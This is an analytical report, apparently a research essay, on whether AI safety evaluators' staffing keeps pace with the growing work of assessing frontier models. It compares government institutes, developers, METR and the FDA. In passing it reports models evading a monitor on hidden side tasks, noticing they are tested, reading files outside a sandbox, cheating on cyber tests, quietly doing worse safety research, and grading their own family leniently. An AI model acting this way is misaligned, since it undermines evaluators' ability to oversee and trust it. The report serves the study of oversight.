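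The most serious loss for outsiders came in June, when the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its model assessments. Until then, outsiders could at least count the reports. The halt doesn't seem to have been complete. NIST's website has a CAISSI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and in July UK AISI published a joint assessment with CAISSI of Kimi K3. The halt may have begun late in June, or officials may have made an exception for Chinese models. Either way, the published reports no longer show how much CAISSI tests US models. A gap in reports after June isn't evidence that the testing stopped, and two sources told Transformer that it continues.

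### The EU AI Office

The European Commission set up the EU AI Office in 2024. Unlike the British and US centres, it enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026. Through the Office, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

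The Office doesn't have to test each model before release. For developers that have signed the Code of Practice, its regular work is to read their Model Reports and updates and judge whether the evidence is good enough. If ten developers each had one model that needed a report or update every six months, the Office would get 20 documents a year. If two experts spent two weeks on each, the reviews would take 3,200 hours a year, about the workload of two full-time staff. An investigation that required the Office to run its own tests would take far more time.

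In 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff, and the Commission had originally planned for about 140. That is more than CAISSI has and comparable to UK AISI, but the Office also handles AI research funding, innovation policy and other parts of the AI Act. Only one of its units specialises in the safety of advanced models. The Commission plans to buy some of the technical expertise from outside, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of work on risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Office doesn't publish how many models it tests, so the ratio of models to staff can't be calculated.

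### Too little money or too little authority

Much of the US debate has been about CAISSI's budget, and the proposals vary widely.

| Proposal | Funding per year |
|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in Congress | $20 million |
| IFP's "limited" version of the centre | $26 million |
| President's budget request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's "equipped" version | $84 million |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million |
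| Federation of American Scientists, 2025 | $67 million to $155 million |

The last proposal, from the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, would also fund 80 to 150 technical staff and add $155 million to $275 million in setup costs, much of it for highly secure computing. IFP argues that the administration's 2027 request, which was prepared before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out, is no longer enough.

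The comparison with Britain supports the case for more money. Like CAISSI, UK AISI has no legal power over developers, yet it seems to find more weaknesses. Transformer points out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISSI. This isn't conclusive, because CAISSI may report problems to developers privately, and the administration had by then restricted what it could publish. But one would expect such a difference if UK AISI had three times as many people as CAISSI.

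Transformer argues that money alone won't fix the problem, because nobody in the federal government or at the companies has to listen to CAISSI. CAISSI had apparently tested the model only days before the administration put export controls on Mythos and Fable. Fall knew the technical findings. Yet according to Transformer, the outcome depended on a contest between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the test results seem to have had little influence. A larger budget wouldn't have changed that, kept Burns in his job or kept the reports on the website.

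Events in Britain also show that funding does not guarantee access to new models. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. During that time the institute had its staff and budget but had to wait for the US government before it could test the newest models. If the US made the same request again, the speed of its agencies would limit how early British testers could start.

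Both explanations seem right to me. Money determines how many tests CAISI can run and how thorough they are, while authority determines whether it gets the models in time and whether anyone acts on the results. For the workload-to-staff ratio, the shortage of money matters more, and it is large. The $20 million bill would roughly double the appropriation, but Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that to let CAISI do what it already does "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

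The draft Great American AI Act would give CAISSI more authority and more work. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor, though they wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, and CAISSI would license and oversee the auditing organisations. Private auditors would do most of the testing, but CAISSI would need staff who can judge the quality of their audits. Without new hires, it would have to move people from testing models to this work.

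## What automation and reuse save, and what harder models add

AI models now do much of the testing and reading that people used to do, and developers skip some tests for weaker models. But more capable models make old tests useless and need checks that their predecessors didn't, so the hours staff spend on each assessment could be going up or down.

### One model tests, another grades

In an automated behavioural audit, AI models test another model and grade how it behaves. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 worked roughly like this:

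1. Staff wrote most of a list of about 2,100 short descriptions of situations, some of which tempt a model to misbehave.
2. An "investigator" model acted out each situation. It played the user, made up the results of tools, and could rewind the conversation to try something else. In some sessions the tested model had real tools on an isolated computer.
3. A "judge" model read each transcript and scored it on several dozen kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving the user or trying to get out of the test environment.
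4. Experts read a sample of the transcripts themselves.

The audit had about 4,100 sessions because two investigators each tried the conversation scenarios. At 20 minutes per session, one person would need about 1,370 hours, or 34 working weeks, to read and score them all. The whole alignment assessment produced tens of thousands of transcripts, and Anthropic's experts read hundreds of them.

Much of the benefit is wider coverage for about the same staff time, since nobody would run 4,100 sessions if people had to read them all. Those 34 weeks therefore shouldn't be counted as hours saved.

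Reusing the list of situations is a more definite saving. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's method in April 2026, reports 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 descriptions. Anthropic must therefore have added at least 950 descriptions in five months. Writing them at 15 minutes each would take about 240 hours, but the company can reuse the list for each new model. Anthropic also ran about 4,100 sessions on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which came out later in September.

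Anthropic's descriptions of the human effort are too vague to show a trend. It reported "hundreds of hours of expert time" on the alignment assessment for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and "many person-days" for Mythos 5.1. Since 200 hours is 25 eight-hour days, the two phrases could describe the same amount of work.

AI models can also build the tests. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that needs only a description of a behaviour and some settings from the researcher. AI models then write the scenarios, act them out and score the results. The team built tests for four behaviours in a few days and ran them on 16 models, with three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, or 19,200 transcripts in total. The researcher still has to check in early samples that the scenarios capture the intended behaviour, which is the most hands-on part of the work.

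Gupta and colleagues tested how well AI judges agree with people by scoring 40 transcripts by hand and having 11 models score the same ones. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 means identical rankings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. Opus agreed with people most often about the highest and lowest scores, which matter most for deciding whether a behaviour is present.

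This is good agreement, but 40 transcripts is a small sample, and the true figure for Opus could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. The researchers had also improved the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably inflates both models' agreement figures. Consistency also varied between models. When GPT-5 scored the same transcript five times, its scores often differed, while Claude Sonnet 4's almost never did.

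Bloom is also a different tool from the one Anthropic used for the main audit, where the judge was the newer Claude Mythos 5. The 0.86 figure doesn't show whether a newer model grades better than Opus 4.1, though it may well do so.

### Testing weaker models less

Tiered testing saves the most when it lets a developer skip tests on people. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic asked people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Each group had eight to ten people and up to two days, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded their plans. If everyone in both groups worked two full eight-hour days, they would spend 256 to 320 hours on the task, not counting the time needed for recruitment and grading.

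Anthropic skipped human trials for Claude Haiku 5.5, which wasn't at the frontier, and used four automated tests to check the skills needed to make known weapons. It could skip the trials partly because it already assumed that Haiku could help with such weapons and had added filters for that risk. Even if Haiku had done very well in a human trial, the safeguards would probably not have changed.

Anthropic makes the same assumption about its strongest models. This saves the work of proving that a model is harmless, but the company then has to spend some of the saved hours maintaining and testing the filters, controlling who gets exemptions and running a bug bounty.

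For the higher danger thresholds, a developer can apply its conclusion about a stronger model to a weaker one, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. This works only if the weaker model is also weaker at the relevant skills. Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 on Anthropic's general capability index and Opus 5.5 scored 169.12, a small gap on which to base a safety conclusion. Anthropic had better evidence on biological weapons, because Sonnet struggled with long, open-ended research tasks. Average scores can also mislead. Haiku 5.5 did better than both Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test of predicting RNA sequence properties, though it had trouble using its predictions to design new sequences. A developer therefore has to run at least some tests on the weaker model before skipping the rest.

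A model can't inherit good behaviour in this way. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 didn't advance the capability frontier, yet rated its alignment risk higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, although still very low. One test measured whether a model could secretly carry out a harmful side task with its reasoning hidden from a monitor. Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 49%. Part of the difference was that Haiku often declined to try, which nobody could have predicted from its lower ability. Tiered testing can therefore remove most of the expert work on weapons, but much less of the alignment work.

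### Stopping early and reading less

Government testers have also built tools to save time. UK AISI's optstop controls how many times a test is repeated. It continues when the result is uncertain and stops when the estimate is precise or stable enough.

Varying the number of attempts by task saves runs because success rates near 0% or 100% take fewer attempts to estimate. To estimate a success rate *p* to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / 0.05² attempts. That is about 384 attempts if the model succeeds half the time, but only 73 if it succeeds 95% of the time. A fixed rule of 384 attempts per task would therefore waste most of the runs spent on tasks that the model almost always passes or fails.

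Most of this saving is in computing, because a program makes the attempts. But there are also fewer transcripts to check, and an institute with only a week or two of access to a model can use the time saved to run another test.

Transect, another of the institute's tools, helps people follow what an AI agent did over a long task, choose the parts that need a closer look, and check their interpretation against the transcript. The institute has also released Inspect Scout, which analyses large numbers of transcripts.

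Using an AI model to sort transcripts this way could save people a lot of time. *Section 4b*, another third-party summary of an Anthropic card, reports that an AI model reviewed 1,000 test transcripts for signs that a model was deliberately underperforming. It passed 20 on to people, who found one possible case. If each transcript takes half an hour to read, people spent 10 hours instead of 500, a saving of 98%. This is only safe if the other 980 transcripts contained nothing important, and people would have to read a random sample of them to check.

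Developers can reuse human test results as well as software. In an RNA sequence design test, Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with 57 people whom the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had tested since 2018. Anthropic therefore didn't have to recruit specialists again to measure human performance.

### When a test stops working

Some of the most demanding tests have quickly become too easy. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and Anthropic concluded that it could no longer use its existing cyber benchmarks to track progress.

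UK AISI has a more realistic kind of test called a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model has to break into through a long series of steps. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended range in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 was the second to complete one of its simulated attacks. On 1 December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten its hardest range in every completed run. Models went from first beating the small range to regularly beating the hardest one in eight months.

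Running such a test can be cheap, at a median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but building a harder one may be expensive. A model may have read about any published software flaw during training, so a harder benchmark may need real, unpublished flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each would become much less useful for testing once it was public. The price could fall because AI models now find many flaws, but someone would still have to confirm that each one works and build a task around it.

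Even a recently updated test can become too easy to measure a new model's ability. In July, Anthropic tested Opus 5 on an updated simulation of a harmful influence campaign and found the model well below the ability needed to run one unaided. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored within the range linked to a higher risk threshold on what appears to be the same test. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the campaign's targets were simulated people.

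Other tests measure the wrong thing. Anthropic plans to drop a test of designing DNA fragments that get past gene synthesis companies' screening, because its automatic scoring could reject approaches that would work and accept designs that wouldn't produce a functioning virus.

The more models a test can be used on, the fewer hours building it adds to each assessment. Suppose a test takes 400 hours to build and the developer releases a model every month. If the test remains useful for a year, building it adds about 33 hours to each assessment. If it remains useful for only three months, it adds about 133. Faster progress therefore increases the work per assessment by shortening a test's useful life, even if the test takes no longer to build.

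Stronger agents also take longer to test. UK AISI found that raising an agent's compute limit changes its measured ability and how fast frontier models appear to improve. Testers therefore have to run agents for longer, which produces longer transcripts.

### Checks that weaker models didn't need

If a weak model fails an easy test of weapons knowledge, that alone is good evidence that it can't do much harm, but such a test can't show the same for a strong model. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test where experts averaged 0.22, and it exceeded the warning level on both of Anthropic's long virology tasks. These results neither prove nor rule out that the model could help someone make a weapon, so the developer has to assume it could or pay people to investigate.

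The same thing happened with AI research. If a model scored below certain thresholds, Anthropic could easily rule out that it could replace an entry-level researcher, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. Anthropic instead relied on staff impressions and a survey, in which none of the 16 participants thought the model could fully do such a job. A survey of 16 people takes little time but is a weak replacement for a test. Anthropic expected to depend more on expert judgement in future.

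Tests with people are much slower than automated tests, as Anthropic's exercises for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 showed. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found a trial of this kind at only one of the seven developers it compared. If other developers adopt such trials, their hours per assessment will rise.

If a model notices it is being tested, the results of a finished test can become unusable. Anthropic left the full results of a test on blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime out of the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card, according to a passage quoted by the blogger Willison (2025). The test consisted of many versions of three basic stories, and the model often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic no longer trusted the model's behaviour in the test to match what it would do in a real situation.

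Making tests more realistic takes engineering time, because small clues can reveal that they are tests. In April, UK AISI put an AI agent in a closed-off test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

Someone also has to read enough of the transcripts to tell whether the model cheated. UK AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability tests, so a high score may mean that the model found a way around the task.

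Security became a larger part of the work after models broke into real systems during tests in the summer of 2026. In one of UK AISI's own cyber tests, AI agents acted against real people and organisations. On 1 October, the institute described its security changes and the work that remained.

Even a mild incident takes time to handle. An outside partner testing Claude Fable 5.1 found that in one of thousands of attempts, the model had used a compiler to read files outside its test environment. The partner fixed the hole, searched its older results, and found that Claude Fable 5 had done the same thing. Anthropic then had to judge how serious the incident was and report it. It also added tests for this kind of escape to its audit.

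AI can do some of the security work. UK AISI has used frontier models to look for mistakes in how its research platform is set up. But people will probably check this work carefully, because another mistake could let a model attack someone outside the test.

### How far to trust AI with the work

Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was testing it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure, according to the model's card. A misaligned model could have used this access to make itself look safer.

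Anthropic didn't think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It argued that its normal training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, and that it had found no evidence of any. The second reason is slightly circular, because some of the evidence may have passed through code that the model had helped to fix. Anthropic also warned about a more ordinary danger, which is that people in a hurry accept changes they don't fully understand. An accidental bug in the scoring could hide a problem just as well as sabotage could.

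Agreement between AI models is weaker evidence if they share the same faults. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes this objection to Anthropic's methods, since most of the evaluating models came from the same family as the model under test. There is some direct evidence of bias. Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when it was told that Claude had written them, the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to do so. The judge in that audit was Mythos 5, not Mythos 5.1, but developers often use their newest models to grade the next ones.

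An older model can also be too weak for the job. Anthropic used older models to check its computer-use training tasks for loopholes, but they missed some that newer models later found. After manual review found the problem, staff audited every task environment of this kind and found that about half rewarded cheating or made it possible. Anthropic has since found that weaker models catch more loopholes when given more computing time and better instructions, so this checking may become easier to automate.

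The audits have also missed important problems. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, rather than its own internal tests, caught the recent incidents, and that its audit has thin coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together. Rare behaviour is even harder to catch. If a model misbehaves in one session out of 10,000, an audit of 4,100 sessions has only about a one in three chance of including even one such session, however good the judge is.

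AI does better at checking a document against a known record. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment chapter of the Mythos 5.1 system card, with access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft was misleading. Mythos 5 found it accurate but pointed out omissions, including some known gaps in the audit, and Anthropic replied to these points in the card. Such a review takes little effort and may find things that tired staff would miss. In February, however, Anthropic wrote that Claude didn't yet have the research or analysis skills to be an independent authority on these questions.

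In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. If that can happen in an assessment, people have to check the AI's work even when nothing looks wrong.

Spot checks would use up only part of the saving. Reading a random 5% of 4,100 sessions at 20 minutes each takes about 68 hours. If the judge had missed something serious in 1% of all sessions, the sample would contain about two such sessions, enough to give a warning. A fault that affected only one session in a thousand would probably not appear in the sample.

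For now, it seems reasonable to let AI run the test sessions, sort the transcripts and write test code that people review. It is much less reasonable to let it decide that a model is safe without people checking the evidence.

### How many hours this saves

Suppose a full assessment of a frontier model would take 2,000 hours without AI help or reuse, split equally between four kinds of work. The total is arbitrary but plausible, since the alignment part alone can take hundreds of hours.

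| Work | Hours without AI help or reuse | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up, running and repairing automated tests | 500 | 200 to 300 |
| Reading transcripts and investigating behaviour | 500 | 250 to 400 |
| Expert red-teaming and human trials | 500 | 0 to 50 |
| Writing, checking and deciding | 500 | 50 to 150 |
| Total | 2,000 | 500 to 900 |

Automation and reuse save 25% to 45%. The upper figure for reading transcripts is below the 98% in Anthropic's review of 1,000 transcripts because people still have to investigate what the AI finds and check for what it missed. Experts save little time in red-teaming because the test consists of their own attempts.

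The harder checks might add 300 to 800 hours. The low figure covers replacing tests, dealing with models that notice they are being tested, and improving security. The high figure also includes an exercise with human participants like the one for Mythos 5.2, which took over 400 more hours of participants' time than the previous one. Assessing a frontier model would then take 1,400 to 2,300 hours, a net change of -30% to +15%.

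If the developer skips all 500 hours of expert and human testing for a weaker model, it saves 1,000 to 1,350 hours in total. The new checks add back 100 to 300 hours, so the assessment still takes 750 to 1,300 hours, a net saving of 35% to a little over 60%. If a developer gives half its models the full assessment and half the reduced one, its average net saving would be roughly 10% to 45%.

The equal split between the four kinds of work is a guess. If experts and human trials took up half of the 2,000 hours, the saving on a frontier model before the new checks would be only about 17% to 33%. The hours for securing test environments and repairing AI mistakes are also guesses. The figure for agreement between AI judges and people comes from 40 transcripts and one developer's tool, and there is no matching figure for how often a judge misses rare, serious behaviour. Nearly all the detailed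 evidence comes from Anthropic, so the range is even less certain for OpenAI and Google.

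## Counting staff at developers and independent evaluators and comparing growth rates

Developers don't publish how many people assess their models, so outsiders have to rely on journalists' estimates, team pages and job adverts. These sources are good enough to estimate a rough growth rate, but they give very different totals.

### The whole field

The best-known estimate of how many people work on AI safety is Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022). It put the total at about 400 full-time workers, with 300 doing technical work and 100 doing other work such as policy. A September 2025 update raised the total to about 1,100, with 600 in technical roles and 500 in other roles.

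| Group | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Other | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

Some of this growth may reflect a more complete list of organisations. McAleese also fitted a curve to the number of technical staff in each year since 2010, which gave growth of 21% a year. The range of 21% to 26% is more relevant than 40% for a comparison with assessment work, because most of the extra growth was in policy, governance and advocacy.

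McAleese found organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites to estimate how many people worked at each. The estimates err in both directions. The list had 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. It had 25 people at a Cambridge research centre, where someone thought that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. The list also leaves out people who work on AI safety at organisations that don't describe themselves that way.

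### Safety staff at the developers

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson tried to count the safety staff at the largest developers in March 2026 and called the result a "rough estimate" (Olson 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*). According to a summary of the column in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their combined workforce of more than 11,000.

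The summary gives about 200 people for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. If both figures are part of Olson's total, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 between them. McAleese's 2025 figures for the same companies are far lower:

| Developer | McAleese's list, September 2025 | Olson's count, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | about 200 |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | about 170 together with Anthropic |
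| Anthropic | 40 | about 170 together with Google DeepMind |
| xAI | not listed | 2 or 3 |
| Total | 105 | about 373 |

The figures for OpenAI differ by a factor of eight, which six months of hiring can't explain. The most likely reason is that the counts include different jobs. McAleese looked for teams working full-time on technical safety research, plus a few governance staff, and estimated the size of some teams from the research they published. That method misses people who test models but don't publish papers. Mentat notes that Olson's column doesn't define a safety role, and that alignment research, red-teaming, policy and "trust and safety" (which deals with abuse by users) are different jobs.

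Neither count shows how fast the developers' safety teams are growing, because nobody has repeated either with the same method. Mentat mentions a report that OpenAI planned to nearly double its total headcount in 2026. Safety staff would nearly double too if they stayed at the same share of the workforce, but that assumption is probably optimistic, since the company may be hiring mainly engineers and salespeople.

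### METR and Apollo Research

The record for METR is better because it is small and mentions its size in public.

| Date | METR staff | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About April 2025 | about 25 | METR's own job advert |
| September 2025 | 31 | McAleese's list |
| Summer 2026 | 35 | a journalist's visit to its office |

METR's earliest staff figure is in its job advert *Operations Lead*. The latest is in 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese financial site's August 2026 summary of a Business Insider article. Between the two, METR's staff grew by about 30% a year. From September 2025 to summer 2026 the rate was only about 16%, but METR has so few people that two or three hires change the rate noticeably.

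Hiring, rather than money, seems to limit METR's growth. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the funds to become many times larger but couldn't find enough suitable people, even though it advertised salaries of up to $503,000.

For Apollo Research, McAleese's list gives 19 people in 2025. That is a useful indication of its size, but one figure can't show growth.

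Other evaluators will probably have the same trouble hiring. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the right skills to staff the strictest auditing systems lawmakers have proposed, and that training more may take longer than many expect. New auditing firms would also compete with METR, Apollo Research, the developers and governments for the same people. A person who moves from METR to a new auditor adds to the auditor's headcount but not to the total number of assessors.

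### How many of them assess releases

Most people in these totals don't assess releases. Many study how models work internally, develop new training methods or write about policy. This work may improve later assessments, but it doesn't add staff time for testing the next model.

McAleese's list gives each technical organisation a main subject, so it can be used to roughly separate evaluation organisations from the others. Only three have evaluations as their main subject: METR with 31 people, Apollo Research with 19 and UK AISI with 50. Together they have 100 people, or 9% of the whole field.

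This estimate is too low because it leaves out the developers' own assessors, who do most of the assessments. If between a quarter and a half of Olson's 373 people assess releases, including them would add about 90 to 190. The figure of 50 for UK AISI also looks low, since it had more than 100 technical staff by mid-2026. Using 100 would add another 50.

| Who counts | People |
|---|---|
| Everyone in McAleese's 2025 total | about 1,100 |
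| Technical staff only | about 600 |
| Staff of the three evaluation organisations | 100 |
| The same three, with the higher UK AISI figure and a guess for developers | about 240 to 340 |

The number of people available to assess models is therefore probably a quarter to a third of the usual field-wide figure, possibly less, and these people spend much of their time on other work.

In November 2026, METR's team page listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, in addition to leaders and policy staff. The technical staff do research as well as assessments. For example, eight of them are among the 11 contributors to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presented tests of models that were already public. Such tests help track how fast AI is improving, but they don't determine whether a particular model is safe to release.

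METR has also begun to advertise for people who mainly run tests. Its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* job is separate from its research jobs, which suggests that running evaluations takes enough time to need its own staff.

A single project can occupy a large share of a small organisation's staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees, about a sixth of METR's summer headcount, now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Smaller projects need far less staff time. METR reports that one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Those three weeks, or 120 hours at 40 hours a week, are one of the few public figures for the labour in a single outside test.

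Counting only assessors gives a much smaller total than counting all safety staff, but the two counts grow at the same rate unless the share of staff who assess releases changes. Suppose an evaluator grows from 25 people to 35, while the share who assess releases falls from 60% to 40%. Its headcount rises by 40%, but its number of assessors falls from 15 to 14. Something like this could happen at an evaluator that takes on more research or incident investigations, and the total headcount wouldn't show the drop.

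### The formula

The staff figures can now be compared with the work. The hours of assessment work in a year are:

W = N × H × (1 − A)

- **N** is the number of assessed items.
- **H** is the average number of human hours an item would need if staff still used the methods of a chosen base year.
- **A** is the share of those hours that automation, reuse and skipped tests have saved since the base year.

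The workload-to-staff ratio is W divided by the available staff hours. H measures how much there is to check, so it can rise even as staff get faster. For example, if a new model needs a test for hidden sabotage that nobody ran on its predecessor, H rises by the hours that test would take with the old methods. A accounts for any time that AI saves on the test.

If each growth figure is a multiple of the base year (so that 1.3 means 30% more), the savings needed for a flat ratio are:

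A = 1 − (staff growth) ÷ (N growth × H growth)

Suppose a developer assesses 10 items in the base year, each takes 2,000 hours, and its staff have exactly the 20,000 hours this requires. A year later it has 20 items, each would take 3,000 hours by the old methods, and its staff have 26,000 hours. Items have doubled, hours per item have grown by half, and staff have grown by 30%. Without savings the work would take 60,000 hours, so the developer has to save 34,000 of them, or 57%:

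A = 1 − 1.3 ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 0.57

Savings of 50% would already be impressive, but the ratio would still rise by 15%. With savings of 65% it would fall by 19%.

The savings also have to keep growing. If items, hours and staff grew at the same rates for a second year, the developer would need to save 81% of the hours the original methods would take, and 92% after a third year. Automating half of the testing once, without further improvement, would help only temporarily.

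There is probably a limit to how much work automation can save. In the earlier example of a 2,000-hour assessment, expert red-teaming and trials with people made up a quarter of the work, and automation saved almost none of it. If that doesn't change, savings can't exceed 75%, and the developer in the example would need to save more than that in the second year.

Designing tests may also be hard to automate. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same update found that models were still improving exponentially on some tasks, mainly those, such as coding, where a computer can check the answer. AI may therefore keep saving time on running tests while people still have to decide what to test. Models could quickly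 get better at designing tests, as they have at many other tasks they recently failed.

### Low, middle and high values

The worked example used round numbers. The table below replaces them with estimates for the change from 2025 to 2026.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in assessed items | 15% | 50% | 90% |
| Growth in hours per item, by 2025 methods | 15% | 28% | 40% |
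| Share of hours saved since 2025 | 18% | 27% | 39% |
| Growth in staff hours | 20% | 30% | 100% |

For assessed items, the low value is the growth in the number of safety documents OpenAI published, adjusted to a full year. This value is probably too low because the 2026 list seems to be missing several documents. The middle value is the approximate growth in the combined number of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the high value is the growth in the number of Anthropic's models alone.

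The figures for hours and savings come from the earlier estimate for a frontier model, in which new checks added 300 to 800 hours to a 2,000-hour assessment, while automation and reuse saved 500 to 900 hours. The percentage saved is lower here than the 25% to 45% given earlier because it is now a share of the larger total, which includes the new checks. For example, saving 500 hours out of 2,800 is 18%.

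That estimate compared current methods with testing that had no AI help or reuse. Developers already had some of both in 2025, so the savings since then are probably smaller than the table assumes. Some of the new checks also existed in 2025, so the estimated growth in hours per item is probably too high as well. These errors partly cancel out.

The low value for staff growth is roughly the long-run growth rate of technical safety workers, and the middle value is METR's growth rate. The high value assumes that OpenAI doubled its workforce and that its safety staff grew at the same rate. Growth close to this is possible, since UK AISI's technical staff roughly tripled in two years.

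With the middle values, the ratio rises by about 8%:

1.5 × 1.28 × 0.73 ÷ 1.3 = 1.08

The developers would need savings of 32% to keep it flat, and the middle estimate is 27%. The inputs are too rough to tell whether the savings would be enough.

Changing one input at a time, with the others kept at their middle values, shows which matters most. A ratio of 1 means no change from 2025.

| Input changed | Ratio with low value | Ratio with high value | Difference |
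|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed items | 0.83 | 1.37 | 0.54 |
| Staff hours | 1.17 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Share of hours saved | 1.21 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Hours per item | 0.97 | 1.18 | 0.21 |

The number of items affects the result most. This is partly reassuring, because items are the easiest input to count and much of the range reflects real differences between companies and between types of document. Staff growth ranks second only because of the assumption about OpenAI. If the high value for staff growth were McAleese's 40% figure for the whole field, the difference it makes to the result would shrink from 0.47 to 0.17, and staff growth would matter least.

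If all the values favour the staff, the ratio is 0.40, so the workload per person would have fallen by more than half. If all are unfavourable, the ratio is 1.82, and the developers would need to cut the workload by 55% to keep up. Neither extreme is likely, because each would require four errors in the same direction.

The formula can also be used to estimate how many more assessment staff each developer would have needed in 2026 than in 2025 to keep pace with its workload. With the middle values for hours and savings, and each developer's own growth adjusted to a full year, Anthropic would have needed about 75% more and Google about 31% more. OpenAI would have needed up to 47% more based on its number of models, but only 7% more based on its number of safety documents. If Anthropic's assessment staff grew only as fast as METR's staff, its ratio of workload to staff rose by about a third.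 If they grew as fast as its number of models, the ratio fell slightly.

However, the overall ratio could stay flat despite a shortage of particular specialists. For example, the virologists' workload could rise steeply because automation saves them so little time. A developer with the data would do better to calculate a separate ratio for each kind of work.

### How the FDA turns forecasts into staff

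The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced a similar problem for decades, as it has to review drug companies' applications on time while its workload grows. Since 1992 the companies have paid fees that fund part of the work, and since 2003 the agency has adjusted the fees for changes in workload.

At first the FDA did this mainly by counting submissions. It took the percentage change in the number of each type, weighted it by that type's share of the work, and added up the results. Eastern Research Group's *Evaluation of FDA Resource Capacity Planning for PDUFA, BsUFA and GDUFA* (2025) describes how the agency added a complexity measure in 2007, based on counts of five review activities, and later dropped it because it didn't work as intended. Outsiders who count system cards, pages and tests are at about this stage now.

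The FDA made progress when its staff began recording their hours all year round. According to FDA's *Resource Capacity Planning and Modernized Time Reporting*, its centre for biological products started in 2018 and its main drug centre in 2019. The agency first used the new method, called the capacity planning adjustment, to set fees for the 2021 fiscal year. It has four steps:

1. **Forecast the submissions.** Statistical models predict the number of each type. In FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the main drug centre expected 127 original applications for new drugs and biological products, up from 115 in 2024. It expected 3,843 meetings with companies, down from 4,028.
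2. **Convert them into staff.** The FDA multiplies each forecast by the average hours per submission over the previous three years. It divides the total by 2,080 hours, a full-time year, and compares the result with the staff it has or expects to have.
3. **Check whether the answer is realistic.** Managers consider whether the increase will last and whether the agency can hire that many people.
4. **Convert the staff into money.** The FDA multiplies the number of extra posts by the full cost of each one, including overheads, and raises the fees to cover it.

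Managers have used the third step only to reduce the number of posts. When the FDA first used the method, the formula showed a need for more than 300 extra posts for prescription drugs, but the agency funded only a small fraction of them, partly because it couldn't hire so many people, according to Citeline's *PDUFA Needs More Than 300 Additional FTEs*. For 2026 the adjustment was zero, because the FDA expected its existing fee income to cover any new staff.

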